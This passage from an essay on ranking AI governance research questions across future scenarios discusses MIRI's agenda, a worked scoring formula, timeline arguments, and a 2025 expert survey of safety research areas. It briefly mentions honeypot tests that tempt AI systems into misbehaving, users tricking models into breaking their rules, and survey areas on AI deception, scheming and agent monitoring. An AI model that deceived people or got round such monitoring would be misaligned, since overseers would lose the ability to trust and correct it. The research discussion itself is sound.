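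The two remaining scenarios get much less attention. Light-Touch has nine marks, three of them "very helpful", and Threat of Sabotage has ten, including two. In the agenda, Barnett and Scher spend about 16 pages on the halt, 15 on the national project, 7 on Light-Touch and 5 on Threat of Sabotage. They cover the last two more briefly because neither seems stable enough or reduces risk enough. None of the 18 starred questions comes from the pages on sabotage, so that scenario affects the list only by adding marks to questions from other sections. For example, the question of whether countries will run out of ways to sabotage each other has no star, though the answer could determine whether the scenario lasts. The 18 questions are therefore probably more robust than the others in the agenda.

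Some of the marks are debatable, and Barnett and Scher don't explain each one. For example, they leave Threat of Sabotage blank for the question of whether governments can control AI by controlling chips. Yet they write that visibility is probably high at present because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. If developers could train dangerous systems on a few hidden chips, rivals might not notice in time to intervene. Changing this blank to "medium" would move the question from two scenarios to three, and from the middle of the list into the robust group.

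### A robust question and a contingent one

Research on the first question in the table, about the computing power that frontier AI needs, could inform several decisions. During a halt, governments could use the answer to decide which data centres to monitor. An American national project could use it to judge whether having more chips than China would be enough to stay ahead. In a standoff based on sabotage, it would help each side estimate how much warning to expect, because large training runs are easier to detect and disrupt than small ones.

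The work is much the same in each scenario, so a team could do most of it without knowing which one will happen. Researchers would measure how quickly algorithms are improving, compare the computing power needed to train a model with that needed to run it, and find out whether developers can spread training across many sites.

But a research question can be useful in several scenarios and have a different answer in each. Barnett and Scher mark research on protecting algorithmic secrets (unpublished techniques that make AI much more capable or cheaper to train) as very helpful in both US National Project and Threat of Sabotage. The national project would want the strongest protection available, whereas Threat of Sabotage requires security that keeps out terrorists but still lets rival governments see each other's progress and interfere with it. A report that only recommended maximum security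 could therefore make Threat of Sabotage less stable, while a report on what different security measures cost and whom they would stop could be useful in both scenarios.

The only question marked for a single scenario is how a US national project would realise that its strategy is too dangerous. Its leaders would need to decide which warning signs to look for and who should respond to them. Barnett and Scher suggest testing AI systems with honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt them into misbehaving. They also suggest studying easier versions of the problem. If developers can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, that is evidence that they will also fail to give it more complicated safety properties. The research is meant to help the project leave this scenario, as Barnett and Scher hope that a project that recognised the danger would start building an off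 switch instead.

This question seems to be contingent partly because of its wording. A private company in Light-Touch would also need to notice that its AI was becoming too dangerous, and many of the same tests would help. The parts about the chain of command in a government project would still be contingent. Barnett and Scher word the related question about safety plans in terms of "an AI project", and they mark it as very helpful in both scenarios. So before a team rejects a contingent question, it should check whether a more general version would apply in other scenarios.

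### Organising by subject instead

Many of these questions would fit just as well in an agenda organised by subject, with chapters on chips, security and international agreements. Barnett and Scher name two earlier works as the most similar to theirs. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024) compares broad strategies, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers the unsolved problems of one field.

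A subject-based agenda is easier for specialists to use. Someone who studies computing power would find four of the 18 starred questions in one chapter: how much computing power frontier AI needs (relevant to four scenarios), whether governments can control AI through chips (two), how to monitor known chips (three), and what it costs to run AI (two). But the chapter heading wouldn't show which scenarios each question is relevant to. If talks on a halt collapsed, a reader with only the subject headings would have to reconsider every question to see whether it still mattered.

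Organising by scenario causes other problems. Barnett and Scher have to repeat some headings, including those on protecting model weights (a trained model's parameters) and algorithmic secrets, under both the halt and the national project. Readers may also miss useful questions. Emergency planning is in the part on a halt, so a reader who thinks a halt is unrealistic might never reach it, even though Barnett and Scher also mark it as very helpful in the US National Project and Light-Touch scenarios.

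They avoid some of this with a separate part, "Understanding the world", for questions that apply broadly, such as what future models will be able to do. The table also solves most of the problem, since readers can look up a question by subject and see which scenarios it serves. A team that already has a subject-based agenda could probably get much of the benefit by adding a column for each scenario, without rewriting the agenda.

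### What MIRI's team worked on next

Barnett and Scher wrote that their team would probably choose its future projects from the agenda. One sub-question under monitoring was to draft an initial agreement for countries to use, and members of the team soon did something close to that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a halt that would still allow safer uses of AI. Countries would limit the number of calculations used in training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. They would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, although advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will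 doesn't yet exist.

Judging by their titles and summaries, several other publications address starred questions. Two papers on MIRI's list from June 2026 are about monitoring. One investigates whether signals from AI chips can reveal hidden training. The other shows how to predict and reproduce a chip's rounding decisions exactly, which could help an inspector check what the chip has been running. A paper from May 2026 examines whether developers could escape controls on chips by spreading training across many locations, which bears on whether governments can control AI through chips at all.

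A December 2025 MIRI analysis addressed the question about computing requirements. It suggested that "catch-up" algorithmic progress might reduce the computing needed to match earlier models by a factor of 60 each year. If that is right, a capability that takes 60,000 chips to reproduce this year would take only about 1,000 next year, so a halt that monitored only the largest data centres would soon miss dangerous projects.

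These publications address four starred questions: the design of an off switch, how to monitor chips, whether controls on chips can work, and how computing requirements are changing. Barnett and Scher mark all four as very helpful for a halt, and MIRI describes its current focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. They also mark two of the four as very helpful in US National Project, so some of this work would be useful even without a halt.

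It is hard to tell how much the scenarios influenced these choices. In November 2024, six months before the agenda came out, Scher and his colleague Lisa Thiergart had published a report on verifying international AI agreements. The team might well have continued working on verification without the scenarios. A project that the team dropped or took up because of the table would be evidence that the method had changed its priorities.

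### Convergence Analysis and the AI Clarity programme

A year before MIRI's agenda, Convergence Analysis announced a scenario programme called AI Clarity. Convergence planned to gather other people's scenarios, generate more by recombining their parameters, and evaluate strategies for AI safety and governance across the whole set. It gave special attention to scenarios in which transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives within ten years.

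Convergence Analysis wanted to compare strategies, whereas Barnett and Scher compare research questions. Comparing strategies can also produce research questions, because when a strategy does well in only one scenario, a team can ask what would have to be true for it to work in the others. But the comparison doesn't show which uncertainty a researcher should try to resolve first, or whether anyone could resolve it in time, so MIRI's table is a more direct way to choose research.

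Convergence Analysis later reported that AI Clarity had published ten articles and reports in 2024, totalling over 170 pages. One described four scenarios based on whether advanced AI acts as an agent and whether it seeks power by default. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, written with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures, came closest to the original plan. It evaluated three strategies (cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium) under different assumptions about when advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to align with human intentions. This is a good start, but it leaves out many plausible scenarios.

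The programme also seems to have led Convergence Analysis to a new subject. In October 2024, the organisation and its partners brought 25 experts to Boston to consider the economic effects of three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. By March 2025, its largest project was about economic policy after the arrival of advanced AI, an area it considered highly neglected. The scenario exercise may have changed its research agenda, but money may also have played a part, since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had paid the conference's full cost of $77,000. This account comes from the organisation's own annual review, in which it also asked for $440,000 to keep operating until the end of 2025.

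Convergence Analysis also founded the AI Scenarios Network, a group of more than 30 researchers. While developing their own scenarios, members of the Centre for Future Generations met regularly with others in the network to share and criticise each other's work. The resulting paper, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), presents the scenarios mainly as a guide for policy decisions. A research team could still apply Barnett and Scher's four questions to each of the Centre's five scenarios. In Arms Race, for example, it could ask what would end the race and what the two governments would need to be able to verify first.

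## Ranking questions by importance and tractability

Barnett and Scher star about 160 of about 400 questions, still far more than a small team can take on. A team can rank the starred questions by scoring each one in every scenario and combining the scores with a formula. The scores will be rough, but writing them down shows which ones the ranking depends on.

### The formula

The value of a question $q$ is

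$$V_q = \sum_s w_s \times I_{q,s} \times T_{q,s}$$

where $w_s$ is the weight of scenario $s$, $I_{q,s}$ is the question's importance in that scenario, and $T_{q,s}$ is its tractability there. The weights add up to 1. Importance is the benefit of a usable answer and tractability is the chance of getting one in time, so their product is the benefit the team can expect from the research if that scenario happens. The formula then averages these benefits across the scenarios. People disagree about whether scenario weights can be probabilities, but the arithmetic works the same way for any weights.

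A team needs to score importance on the same scale in every scenario. If it gives the best question in each scenario a 10, the scores won't show that much more is at stake in some scenarios than in others. It also needs to judge tractability for the same amount of work each time, such as two researchers for a year. If one question needs twice as much work as another, the team should compare value per researcher.

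### An invented example

Suppose a team is choosing among three questions. How could countries verify a treaty that limits AI development? How could outside evaluators get enough access to AI companies' models to test them properly? What should governments do in the first weeks of an AI emergency? Barnett and Scher's agenda includes similar questions, but the scores and weights below are invented.

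The team uses three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI progress slows and governments have about ten years to make the main decisions. In the continued scenario, progress keeps its present pace and they have about five years. In the take-off scenario, AI greatly speeds up AI research and they have about two. Each cell of the table shows a question's importance (0 to 10) multiplied by its tractability (0 to 1).

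| Question | Slow (weight 0.3) | Continued (weight 0.5) | Take-off (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Evaluator access | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Emergency plan | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 |

For the emergency plan, the formula gives $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 2.4 + 0.2 \times 5.0 = 2.38$. The next table shows this total for each question and how the results change if the team ignores tractability or uses different weights.

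| Question | Importance alone | Full formula | Full formula with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification | 5.4 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| Evaluator access | 4.5 | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| Emergency plan | 4.3 | 2.38 | 1.76 |

Treaty verification ranks first and the emergency plan last on importance alone, but the full formula reverses the order. Verification matters most in the take-off scenario, where the team would almost certainly finish too late. The emergency plan is nearly useless in the slow scenario, but a small team could write one in months. The plan gets about 42% of its value from a scenario with only 20% of the weight.

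In this example, evaluator access has a higher product than verification in all three scenarios, so no choice of weights could put verification first. Unlike the ranking itself, this conclusion doesn't require the team to agree on weights, but it does depend on the scores. If verification's tractability in take-off were 0.5 instead of 0.1, its total would be 2.40 and it would narrowly come first. So a team that cares about verification might look for a part of the problem that it could finish in two years.

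The emergency plan's lead is also fragile. If the plan's importance in take-off were 7 instead of 10, its total would fall to 2.08, just below that of evaluator access. Few people could defend a 10 over a 7 with much confidence, so the team should probably treat the two questions as nearly tied.

### Why tractability depends on the scenario

Each question needs a separate tractability score for each scenario because, even if the researchers and methods are the same, the deadline is much earlier in some scenarios. For example, researchers might need several years to design a way of verifying a treaty, test it on real chips and convince two suspicious governments that it works. They would have enough time for this in the slow scenario but not in take-off.

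Multiplying a question's average importance by its average tractability would overrate questions that are most important when there is least time. For verification, the weighted averages are 5.4 for importance and 0.37 for tractability, which gives a score of 2.00. Multiplying the two within each scenario and then averaging gives the correct score, 1.68. Using the averages would raise the emergency plan's score much less, from 2.38 to 2.49, because its tractability hardly varies between scenarios.

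In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026), a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates how much value his own work loses because it might arrive too late. He thinks a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best option about half the time after accounting for how soon AI might transform the world.

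The 80% figure assumes the book would be equally valuable in early and late futures. If a project is most valuable in the early ones, as verification is in the example, the loss is greater. Ord's estimate also covers only projects that become worthless after the deadline. An unfinished verification design might still help governments that have to improvise.

Fast scenarios don't always make research less tractable. AI systems may be able to do much of the work themselves, and a frightening event could persuade companies and governments to share information they now keep secret. A reader's comment on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* describes a strategy of starting long research projects now so that AI agents can finish them in a couple of years. The reader points out that the priorities would be somewhat different if humans were expected to finish the work. A team using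 this strategy might concentrate on defining the problem and finding ways to check answers. The strategy seems more promising for the mathematics of verification than for persuading two governments to trust the verification, which even very capable AI probably can't speed up much.

Many researchers seem not to assess how tractable a problem would be in each scenario. A commenter on Ord's post had seen almost no reports on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that asked how anyone would solve them if timelines were short. A team that scores tractability separately for each scenario has to consider that question.

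### Break-even weights

A team can often rank questions even if people never agree on how likely take-off is. In the example, the team is choosing between the emergency plan and evaluator access, so it only has to decide whether take-off's weight is above or below the point where the two are equal.

Let $w$ be the weight on take-off, and suppose the slow and continued scenarios share the rest in their original ratio of 3 to 5. Evaluator access is then worth $2.31(1-w) + 1.2w$ and the emergency plan is worth $1.73(1-w) + 5w$. They are equal when $w$ is about 0.13, and the plan is worth more above that. Two colleagues who give take-off 15% and 60% should therefore both start with the plan, even though they disagree widely about the future. A third who gives it 10% is much closer to the first but should start with evaluator access.

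The break-even point also depends on how the team divides the remaining weight, because the plan does much worse than evaluator access in the slow scenario but only slightly worse in the continued one. If the slow scenario gets no weight, the break-even point falls to about 3%, and if the continued scenario gets none, it rises to about 27%. The plan therefore ranks higher for anyone who gives take-off more than about 27%, however they divide the rest. Publishing these thresholds with the ranking lets readers apply their own weights.

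### Choosing without weights

Some decision rules don't use weights. Maximin, for example, picks the option whose worst possible result is best. The lowest products are 0.9 for verification, 1.2 for evaluator access and 0.6 for the emergency plan, so maximin picks evaluator access.

An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result available in that scenario. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

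| Question | Regret in slow | Regret in continued | Regret in take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification | 1.0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Evaluator access | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Emergency plan | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

The emergency plan is the minimax regret choice, because a team without one in take-off would lose far more than a team that wrote one and didn't need it.

Maximin gives an odd answer here because it is applied only to what the research contributes. The emergency plan scores worst in the slow scenario, where it contributes little because there is less danger to reduce. People who like maximin usually want to protect against the worst world, so they should apply it to how well the world does overall. Suppose that, on the same scale, the world without any of this research would be worth 20 in the slow scenario, 15 in the continued one and 5 in take-off.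 The worst outcome would then be 10 with the emergency plan and 6.2 with evaluator access, so the plan would rank first under maximin.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the other options the rule picks. For example, a colleague might suggest a fourth question, worth 5.0 in the slow scenario and nothing in the other two. Its largest regret is 5.0, so the rule doesn't pick it. But the plan's largest regret rises to 4.4, because the plan now falls much further short of the best option in the slow scenario, while evaluator access stays at 3.8. The team would switch from the plan to evaluator access because of a question it had rejected. The weighted formula doesn't have this problem.

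In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin, 2026), Ord objects to a less formal kind of regret. He thinks people avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made the work obsolete. He considers this feeling a poor guide to whether the decision was right, because a five-year project could lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the best choice if it would otherwise have ten times the impact. Minimax regret at least counts the value a team would miss by avoiding a long project, while people who fear wasted work tend to ignore that value.

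### The value of knowing which scenario is coming

The weighted formula also gives the value of knowing which scenario is coming before choosing. With that knowledge, the team would work on evaluator access in the slow and continued scenarios and on the emergency plan in take-off, for an expected value of $0.3 \times 2.0 + 0.5 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 5.0 = 2.85$. The best choice without it has an expected value of 2.38, so perfect information would add 0.47, or about 20%.

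The team would need to know only whether take-off was coming. Evaluator access is the best choice in both of the other scenarios, so distinguishing between them wouldn't change the decision. Whether an answer would change a decision is a useful test for research on AI timelines, where analysts can spend a long time on distinctions that wouldn't affect what anybody does.

Real forecasts are imperfect, so suppose a study's yes-or-no prediction of take-off is right 80% of the time, whether or not take-off is coming. The team would write the plan if the study predicted take-off and work on evaluator access if it didn't. The expected value would be 2.60, a gain of 0.22, which is a little less than half the gain from perfect information. If the study were right less than about 62% of the time, it would add no value, because even after a "no" the team would give take-off a weight above the break-even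 point and would still write the plan.

A forecast is also more valuable when it can redirect more work. If one researcher leaves the emergency plan to do the 80% study, the team loses 2.38 and gains 0.22 for each remaining researcher. If we ignore delay and diminishing returns, a team would need about a dozen people for the gain to exceed the loss. A team of four should therefore probably rely on other people's forecasts, while a funder that supports hundreds of researchers could easily justify paying for better ones. Barnett and Scher's questions about what future models will be able to do are probably worth more to the field than their effect on any single team suggests.

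Waiting for a forecast also makes a plan less tractable. If a study takes one of the two years available in take-off, the team has only one year left for the plan.

### Neglectedness

So far, the formula assumes that nobody else is working on these questions. If another group answers a question in time, the team's own answer adds little. One way to include this is to multiply by the chance that the others fail:

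$$V_q = \sum_s w_s \times I_{q,s} \times T_{q,s} \times (1 - A_{q,s})$$

where $A_{q,s}$ is the chance that other people would answer question $q$ in time in scenario $s$. This assumes that the team's chance of success doesn't depend on whether others succeed.

In the example, neglectedness can easily determine the ranking. If, in every scenario, other groups had more than a 12% chance of writing a good emergency plan and no chance of solving evaluator access, the team should choose evaluator access. The team would therefore do well to spend a few days finding out who else is writing an emergency plan before starting its own.

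A team risks counting neglectedness twice if its tractability score already reflects how much it could add given what others are doing. A second adjustment would then penalise popular questions too heavily. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that effective altruists give neglectedness more influence than they have justified. A question may have few researchers because it is too hard, or because no relevant decision-maker wants an answer. Some problems also get easier as more people work on them. Verification, for example, needs chip engineers, treaty lawyers and people who understand how inspectors work, so the tenth person might contribute more than the second.

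### Portfolios

A team with two researchers may get more value from putting them on different questions than from putting both on the top one. Suppose a second researcher on the same question adds half as much as the first, perhaps because the first does the easier parts. Two people on the emergency plan would then be worth $2.38 + 1.19 = 3.57$, while one on the plan and one on evaluator access would be worth $2.38 + 2.09 = 4.47$. Splitting up is better unless a second person on the plan would add at least 88% as much as the first.

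The team splits up because of diminishing returns, and would do so even if it knew the weights perfectly and didn't mind risk. Covering several futures is a welcome side effect. Adding the two values assumes they are independent, which is only roughly true. For example, an emergency plan that relies on evaluators to identify the dangerous model would be worth more if somebody had solved the problem of access.

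Ord wants the whole community to think in terms of a portfolio. In the interview with Wiblin, he compares governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which would take years. If it only prepares to evacuate and the eruption comes late, it will have wasted time it could have spent building.

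Ord argues that the community as a whole should cover each plausible timeframe, but that individuals can specialise. Delaney agrees in *What timelines to act on*, and suggests that people at leading AI developers and in important government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. They should do so even if they all hold the same beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, because they would use the same weights in the formula but different tractability scores. A government official might be able to get an emergency plan adopted this year, while a student would need several years to reach a position where they would be asked for one.

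### Should short timelines get extra weight?

Many people who work on AI risk argue that they should give futures where advanced AI arrives soon more attention than their probability alone would justify, because research can change more in those futures. If advanced AI arrives in two years, few others will have had time to start work, so each person contributes a larger share of the total. Society would also be less prepared, which increases the danger, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one.

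Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, disputes part of this. They use "leverage" to mean the impact someone can expect to have if a given timeline turns out to be right, and they compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If automation comes later, researchers have more time to recruit and train colleagues, raise money and understand the problem. Taylor and MacAskill note that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. But governments and other funders will also have had longer to act, which leaves less for any one group to add.

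Taylor and MacAskill's more original point is that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. They each estimated that future's value by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society then reasons and bargains well. A value of 1 would mean that a near-best future was certain.

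| Year AI research is fully automated | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) Both put 2035 highest. They think a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and that a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, someone should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by about 30–50% more in it than in the 2035 one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly meet this condition, but it is less convinced that funders would, because very large sums are hard to spend well in two years. It tentatively favours longer timelines for work on making the future better once humanity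 has avoided a takeover.

These numbers are very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill call some of their inputs "illegible guesses" and admit that on another day they might have put short timelines first. The two also differ by a factor of three to five in their estimates of the future's value, although only the ratios between years affect the argument. The argument is more convincing than the numbers. A team that scores importance should ask what else has to go right for its answer to a question to matter.

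One objection to ranking questions by risk alone is that the most dangerous futures may not be the easiest to improve. If catastrophe is almost certain in take-off whatever anyone does, research on that scenario may achieve little, while research on a future with even odds of catastrophe could achieve more. So a team should score how much its work would change the outcome.

Supporters of short timelines argue, with good reason, that work for early futures has to happen now, whereas people can do the work for late futures later. A reader who replied to Ord adds that work aimed at short timelines also tends to be useful if AI takes longer, and that the reverse is less true in practice. This reader puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. But some work for late futures also has to start early, because founding a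 research field or negotiating a treaty takes many steps that have to happen in order, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against short timelines and started betting on them. He thinks governments, by contrast, pay far too little attention to the chance that transformative AI comes soon. If he is right about both, whether to shift work towards short timelines depends on whose work it is.

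The formula already includes most of the argument about leverage. Stakes affect importance, deadlines affect tractability, and the last factor accounts for how much others will do. Suppose other groups have a 60% chance of answering any of the three questions in the slow scenario, 40% in the continued one and 10% in take-off. The emergency plan then scores 1.69 and evaluator access 1.21, so the plan's lead grows from 0.29 to 0.49 even though the scenario weights stay the same.

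If a team also raises the weight of take-off because research can change more there, it counts the same advantage twice. With the original scores, doubling take-off's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would give the plan 3.04 and evaluator access 1.87, quadrupling the plan's lead. The weight should reflect only how seriously the team takes the scenario, and the scores should reflect what research could achieve there. Keeping weights and scores separate also makes disagreements easier to locate, since two people who both want to prioritise take-off may have different reasons.

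### The 2025 expert survey

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected expert ratings of importance and tractability on a much larger scale, covering 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, led the project. The team drew the areas from earlier reviews, refined the list with about 15 experts, and sorted it into 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had published on these areas, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

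Participants chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either statement. For each of the remaining 76, they multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

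| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
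| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The experts preferred practical work on testing and monitoring. Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds came near the bottom, with a lowest score of 4.67. All but one of the 53 participants rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability.

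As in the invented example, accounting for tractability changed the order. Work on controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces tied for third on importance, with a score of 4.75, but ranked 44th on promise because its tractability averaged only 2.75. Several other kinds of security work followed the same pattern. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes that last more than two years, and that governments are well placed to fund them.

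The exact ranks mean little. The top area had only three importance ratings, all 5s, and a 3 from a fourth expert would have dropped it into a tie for fourth place. The sixth area had 16 ratings on each measure and the least disagreement of any area, so it is probably a safer choice than the first. For other areas, the average hides disagreement. The twelve experts who rated work on AI designs that engineers can prove safe disagreed more than raters did about any other area, so its rank of 45th reflects hardly any of their opinions.

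Participants also chose which fields to rate, presumably often their own, so the scores may be too high. O'Brien and colleagues recruited evenly across categories, but the responses were uneven. Multiplying the scores is questionable too, because "agree" isn't exactly twice "disagree". This probably had little effect on the top of the ranking, since the first five areas keep the same order if the scale runs from 0 to 4 instead.

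A more serious problem for scenario planning is that each expert gave a single pair of ratings for the future as a whole. Building monitoring into AI hardware, which could also help countries verify a treaty, ranked 49th, with an importance rating of 3.57. Experts might have rated it much higher if the survey had told them to assume that governments were negotiating a halt. The two-year deadline also fits the take-off scenario much better than the slow one. A funder who expects ten years before the main decisions should probably rank the difficult security work higher.

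O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy and governance, so their survey has no ratings for questions such as how to plan for an AI emergency. A governance team could adapt the design by asking fewer questions, collecting more ratings for each, and having experts score a shortlist separately in every scenario. If each expert rated 20 questions for importance and tractability in three scenarios, they would give 120 ratings, which is demanding but possible in an afternoon.

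## Whether to put probabilities on scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the OECD's four scenarios because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They found too little evidence to rule out any of the four, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress up to 2030. GO-Science excludes estimates of likelihood from the scope of its 2026 report. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, doesn't go away when someone collects more data or calculates probabilities.

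The UK report still contains some judgements about likelihood. In its key findings, GO-Science expects global competition to continue and the market for frontier AI to remain highly concentrated. The first seems to make Augmented Growth less likely, since it is the only scenario with a top score for cooperation, and the second may make Open Frontier less likely. But readers can't tell whether GO-Science considers these scenarios less likely, or by how much.

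### The case against probabilities

The argument for leaving probabilities out is that experts have no reliable basis for the numbers, that readers will fixate on the most likely scenario, and that sensible preparation depends on a scenario's consequences as well as its probability.

There is fairly strong evidence that experts lack a reliable basis for putting probabilities on scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares two surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. In that one year, the median predicted date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Changing how a survey frames the question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can check how well anyone predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically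 valuable work at least as well as people), because it hasn't arrived. A good record on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to predicting AGI.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) argue more generally that a single invention or political upheaval could dominate the long-term future. They also argue that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so asking them more carefully doesn't solve the problem.

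However, Lempert and colleagues were writing about decisions that depend on events at least 30 years away, and 2030 is much closer. Forecasters seem to have some skill at shorter-term questions about AI. Convergence Analysis reports a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Although 0.207 is only modestly better than that, a team ranking research priorities often needs to know only whether a scenario's weight is above or below a break-even point.

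It is also plausible that readers will dismiss scenarios with low probabilities. Lempert and colleagues observe that decision-makers often reject projections they find unexpected or uncomfortable, and a low probability would give them an excuse to do so. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". But leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent this. Britain's health department dropped the two UK scenarios with the least capable AI from a set that had no probabilities. Probabilities can also lead readers to take a scenario too seriously, since experiments suggest that imagining a scenario in detail makes it seem more probable.

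Lempert and colleagues also object on political grounds that interested parties will choose whatever probabilities support the policy they already want. They probably will, but they can also call whichever scenarios support that policy "plausible", and a number is easier to challenge.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments should plan for even if they think them unlikely. This is a good reason to plan for more than the most likely future, but not to ignore the odds. A team that can prepare for only one of two equally terrible events should care a great deal if one is ten times as likely as the other. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that, taken to extremes, an appeal to catastrophic consequences could justify almost any amount of precaution. Avoiding that requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

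So only the first premise gives a team much reason to avoid probabilities, and it seems to support wide ranges more than silence.

### The case for probabilities

A team that ranks research across several scenarios usually ends up weighting them, even if it doesn't intend to. For example, if it counts how many of MIRI's four scenarios a question would help in, it weights them equally. Rules such as minimax regret are exceptions. Convergence Analysis advocates scenario planning because forecasts are unreliable, but even it acknowledges that weights are hard to avoid. It expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and not others, in which case someone has to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

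Equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how somebody divided the future into scenarios. GO-Science groups its five scenarios into three capability trajectories, with two scenarios in the first, two in the second and only Take-Off in the third. Take-Off would get 20% if the scenarios were weighted equally and 33% if the trajectories were. With the invented scores from the earlier example, the emergency plan would beat evaluator access by 0.16 under the first weighting and by 0.77 under the second. In the OECD set, equal weights also wouldn't reflect the expectations of Hobbs and colleagues' nine experts, whose answers all fell in the two middle scenarios.

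Words like "plausible" can also hide disagreement. One expert might call take-off plausible and mean 2%, while another means 40%. They would choose different research, but a report that recorded only the word would show them agreeing. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, dealt with this by counting an event as plausible only if its forecaster gave it at least a 10% chance.

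Probabilities also let people learn from their mistakes. In 2030, readers will know which UK scenario came closest, but not whether GO-Science's experts had expected it. One result is too little to judge a forecaster by, so a team that wants useful feedback should break its scenarios into dozens of smaller questions with earlier deadlines and score its forecasts on those.

One drawback of publishing the probabilities is that forecasts can change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Similarly, a government that announced a 60% chance of an AI arms race might make one more likely. To avoid this, it could use the figure internally and publish only the resulting priorities.

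A team ranking research should probably write down the weight it gives each scenario, use ranges where it is unsure, and check whether the ranking changes within those ranges. A government office that writes scenarios for every department has less need to assign weights, because each department can choose its own.

### Redrawing the UK scenarios

A team that wants probabilities needs scenarios that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, because probabilities add up to 1 only if exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Neither published set can be given probabilities as it stands.

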